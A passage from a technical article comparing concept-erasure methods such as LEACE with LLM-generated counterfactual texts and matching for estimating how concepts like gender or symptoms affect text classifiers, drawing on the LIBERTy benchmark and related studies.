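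For effect estimation, the counterfactual vector is the more interesting product, because an analyst could run the original classifier head on $h$ and on $h_{w \to m}$ to estimate the effect of swapping the concept instead of erasing it, without a new encoder or head. Saillenfest did not test this use, but did turn the counterfactual vectors of 628 short biographies back into text. MUtE changed 85 per cent of the gendered words correctly, compared with 65 per cent for the better of two simpler methods. It also changed more text that should have stayed the same. When it changed the man in one biography to a woman, it also replaced the Pennsylvania college that granted the degree with one in South Carolina. On a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct counterfactual, MUtE's texts scored 33 and those from the simpler methods about 60. Saillenfest attributes the simpler methods' higher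 scores to edits that barely change the text.

This method also fails when concepts are correlated. The counterfactuals of wordy notes must have the same distribution as real plain notes. Since 90 per cent of the wordy notes describe depressed patients and only 10 per cent of the plain ones do, the map has to change the diagnosis in at least 80 per cent of the wordy notes. Unless the analyst balances the data first, the estimate would mostly measure the effect of the diagnosis.

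### Counterfactual texts from a known causal model

LIBERTy, the benchmark with the simulated nurses that Toker and colleagues published in January 2026, also compares LEACE with methods that use texts. Its causal rules form a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each concept depends on its causes and a random term. The equation for a nurse's department is

$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

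with limits at 0 and 3. $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and $R$ is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for race. Besides the concept values, GPT-4o, the language model from 2024 that writes the interviews, receives a template taken from a real or realistic document and a few facts about the person.

To make a counterfactual, the program keeps every random term, the template and the personal facts, changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o rewrite the text. Suppose $R = 0$ and $\varepsilon_D = 0.7$. A man's department value is then 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing him to a woman gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. One of the published pairs has this same change of gender and department. Toker and colleagues switch off random sampling in GPT-4o, because otherwise chance could produce a completely different story. *Gumbel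 Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses the same problem by treating the language model itself as a set of structural equations.

Toker and colleagues run LEACE on only one of LIBERTy's three data sets, in which a model reads a patient's description and predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The concepts in this data set are symptoms such as headache, which can be absent, unlike concepts such as gender and race in the other data sets. LEACE also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so they apply it only to the three models they fine-tuned themselves.

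Even for symptoms, LEACE is an imperfect fit because it moves the average vectors of patients with and without the symptom to their common average, rather than to the average of patients without it. If half of the patients have a headache, the average vector of the headache patients moves only halfway towards that of the other patients.

The table compares methods on the disease data. The first figure in each cell is the error in the predicted effect, averaged over the three distances from CEBaB (lower is better). The second is order-faithfulness, or how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes raises a label's probability more (higher is better, and guessing gives about 0.5).

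| Model explained | LEACE | Generated counterfactuals | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.73 |

Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated the counterfactuals by editing the original text. Matching finds the three most similar real examples with the desired value of the concept. This version measures similarity with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the disease, and it was by far the best method for all three models. Its error on DeBERTa was very low, probably in part because the matching encoder is also a DeBERTa model trained on the same task.

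LEACE had a slightly lower error than the generated counterfactuals on two models and a much higher one on Qwen-2.5. Neither method ordered the effects on individual patients better than guessing. When Toker and colleagues instead ranked the symptoms by their average importance to each model, LEACE put 62 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 43 per cent for generated counterfactuals and 86 per cent for matching.

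### Whether to edit the text or the vector

In 2020, Feder and colleagues avoided text generation because no program could reliably change one concept and leave the rest alone. That reason no longer holds, since human raters found 94 per cent of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's texts and gave the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both. Toker and colleagues instead attribute the poor scores of generated counterfactuals to Gemini making as few changes as possible, as a person would, without access to the equations that determine what else should change. This would also explain why generated texts did better on CEBaB, where people wrote the reference texts by making small edits.

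Those scores may understate what the approach can do. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and the prompt Toker and colleagues used scored slightly worse than one alternative on all three models in their own comparison. The right reference also depends on the question. For an auditor who wants to know how a classifier responds to a nurse's gender alone, the correct counterfactual is a minimal edit that keeps the department fixed. LIBERTy measures the total effect of gender, so its reference includes the change of department. Choosing CausaLM's control concepts requires causal knowledge too.

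Editing vectors still has an advantage when an analyst has labels for a concept but can't describe it well enough for a person or a language model to rewrite the text. A doctor's style may be such a concept. The labels would be enough for LEACE, which could then process millions of notes with one matrix multiplication each. But the analyst would still have to separate style from everything associated with it, which the labels alone don't do.

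The advantage is clearest when no counterfactual text can exist. No one can write a sentence without parts of speech, but we can still ask how much a language model relies on them. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove this information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model. Its loss at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. With SAL, an older linear method that also meets LEACE's condition but changes the vectors more, the loss rose to 3.24. They conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect. LEACE's smaller figure may still be too high, since even the smallest edit also removes whatever is correlated with the parts of speech.
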